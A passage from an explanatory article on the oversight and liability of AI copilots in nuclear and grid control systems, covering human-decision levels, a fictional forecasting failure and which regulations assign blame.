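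The nuclear and grid examples use regulators' categories, but the working group assigned them to these levels. It calls the person who decides the "command broker". For the top two levels, it also wants extensive testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to try to make it fail.

The "bright line" runs between the highest and middle levels, but a person must make the decision on both sides of it. For generative AI, the main change comes one step lower, where the system may start to act. A read-only copilot is allowed at every level, so the line restricts it very little. Elsewhere, the briefing recommends that regulators restrict AI that "supports or controls" safety-related nuclear applications. "Supports" could include giving advice, which the table permits.

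The working group distinguishes generative AI from deterministic machine learning, which gives the same output for the same input. It would let deterministic models act on their own even in the most critical systems, because engineers can test their behaviour more fully. The argument about testing is reasonable, but a deterministic model can still be consistently wrong.

In one of the briefing's fictional cases, Jim manages electricity demand from car chargers, and his AI assistant advises him to set their limits according to a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw too much power, and the local supply line disconnects. Jim was the command broker and could have refused the advice, but leaving the decision to him did not prevent the failure. The briefing's remedy is an automatic check against live data from the control system, which would have given him a second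 source of evidence and warned him sooner.

### Who answers for a wrong action?

Infrastructure regulations typically bind the companies that own and operate the equipment, not their suppliers, according to the ISA-hosted briefing. A utility that breaks a CIP standard can't pass the violation to its software supplier, and the holder of a nuclear plant's licence remains responsible for its safety. Nuclear control-room operators also hold personal licences, so the NRC can take action against them individually. The AI Act, by contrast, gives duties to both suppliers and the organisations that use their systems.

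CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. This rules out blaming the software, but "humans" could mean the operator, the manager who bought the copilot or the engineer who configured it. The agencies recommend defining everyone's role in advance, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident.

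The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation claims, treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A worker injured after a defective copilot gave wrong advice could claim against its maker. The worker would generally have to show that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult when an operator had decided to act on the advice. The directive doesn't cover damage to equipment used only for business, so who pays for a ruined pump would depend largely on the plant's contract with the supplier.

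None of these rules determines how a court would divide the blame for a wrong answer. If pump B fails because the copilot quoted revision 6, the plant may have left an obsolete sheet in the archive, the supplier may have omitted the filter for revisions in force, and the operator may not have opened the current sheet despite having time. The copilot's log would help investigators separate these causes. Without it, they might have little except the control system's record of what the operator did.
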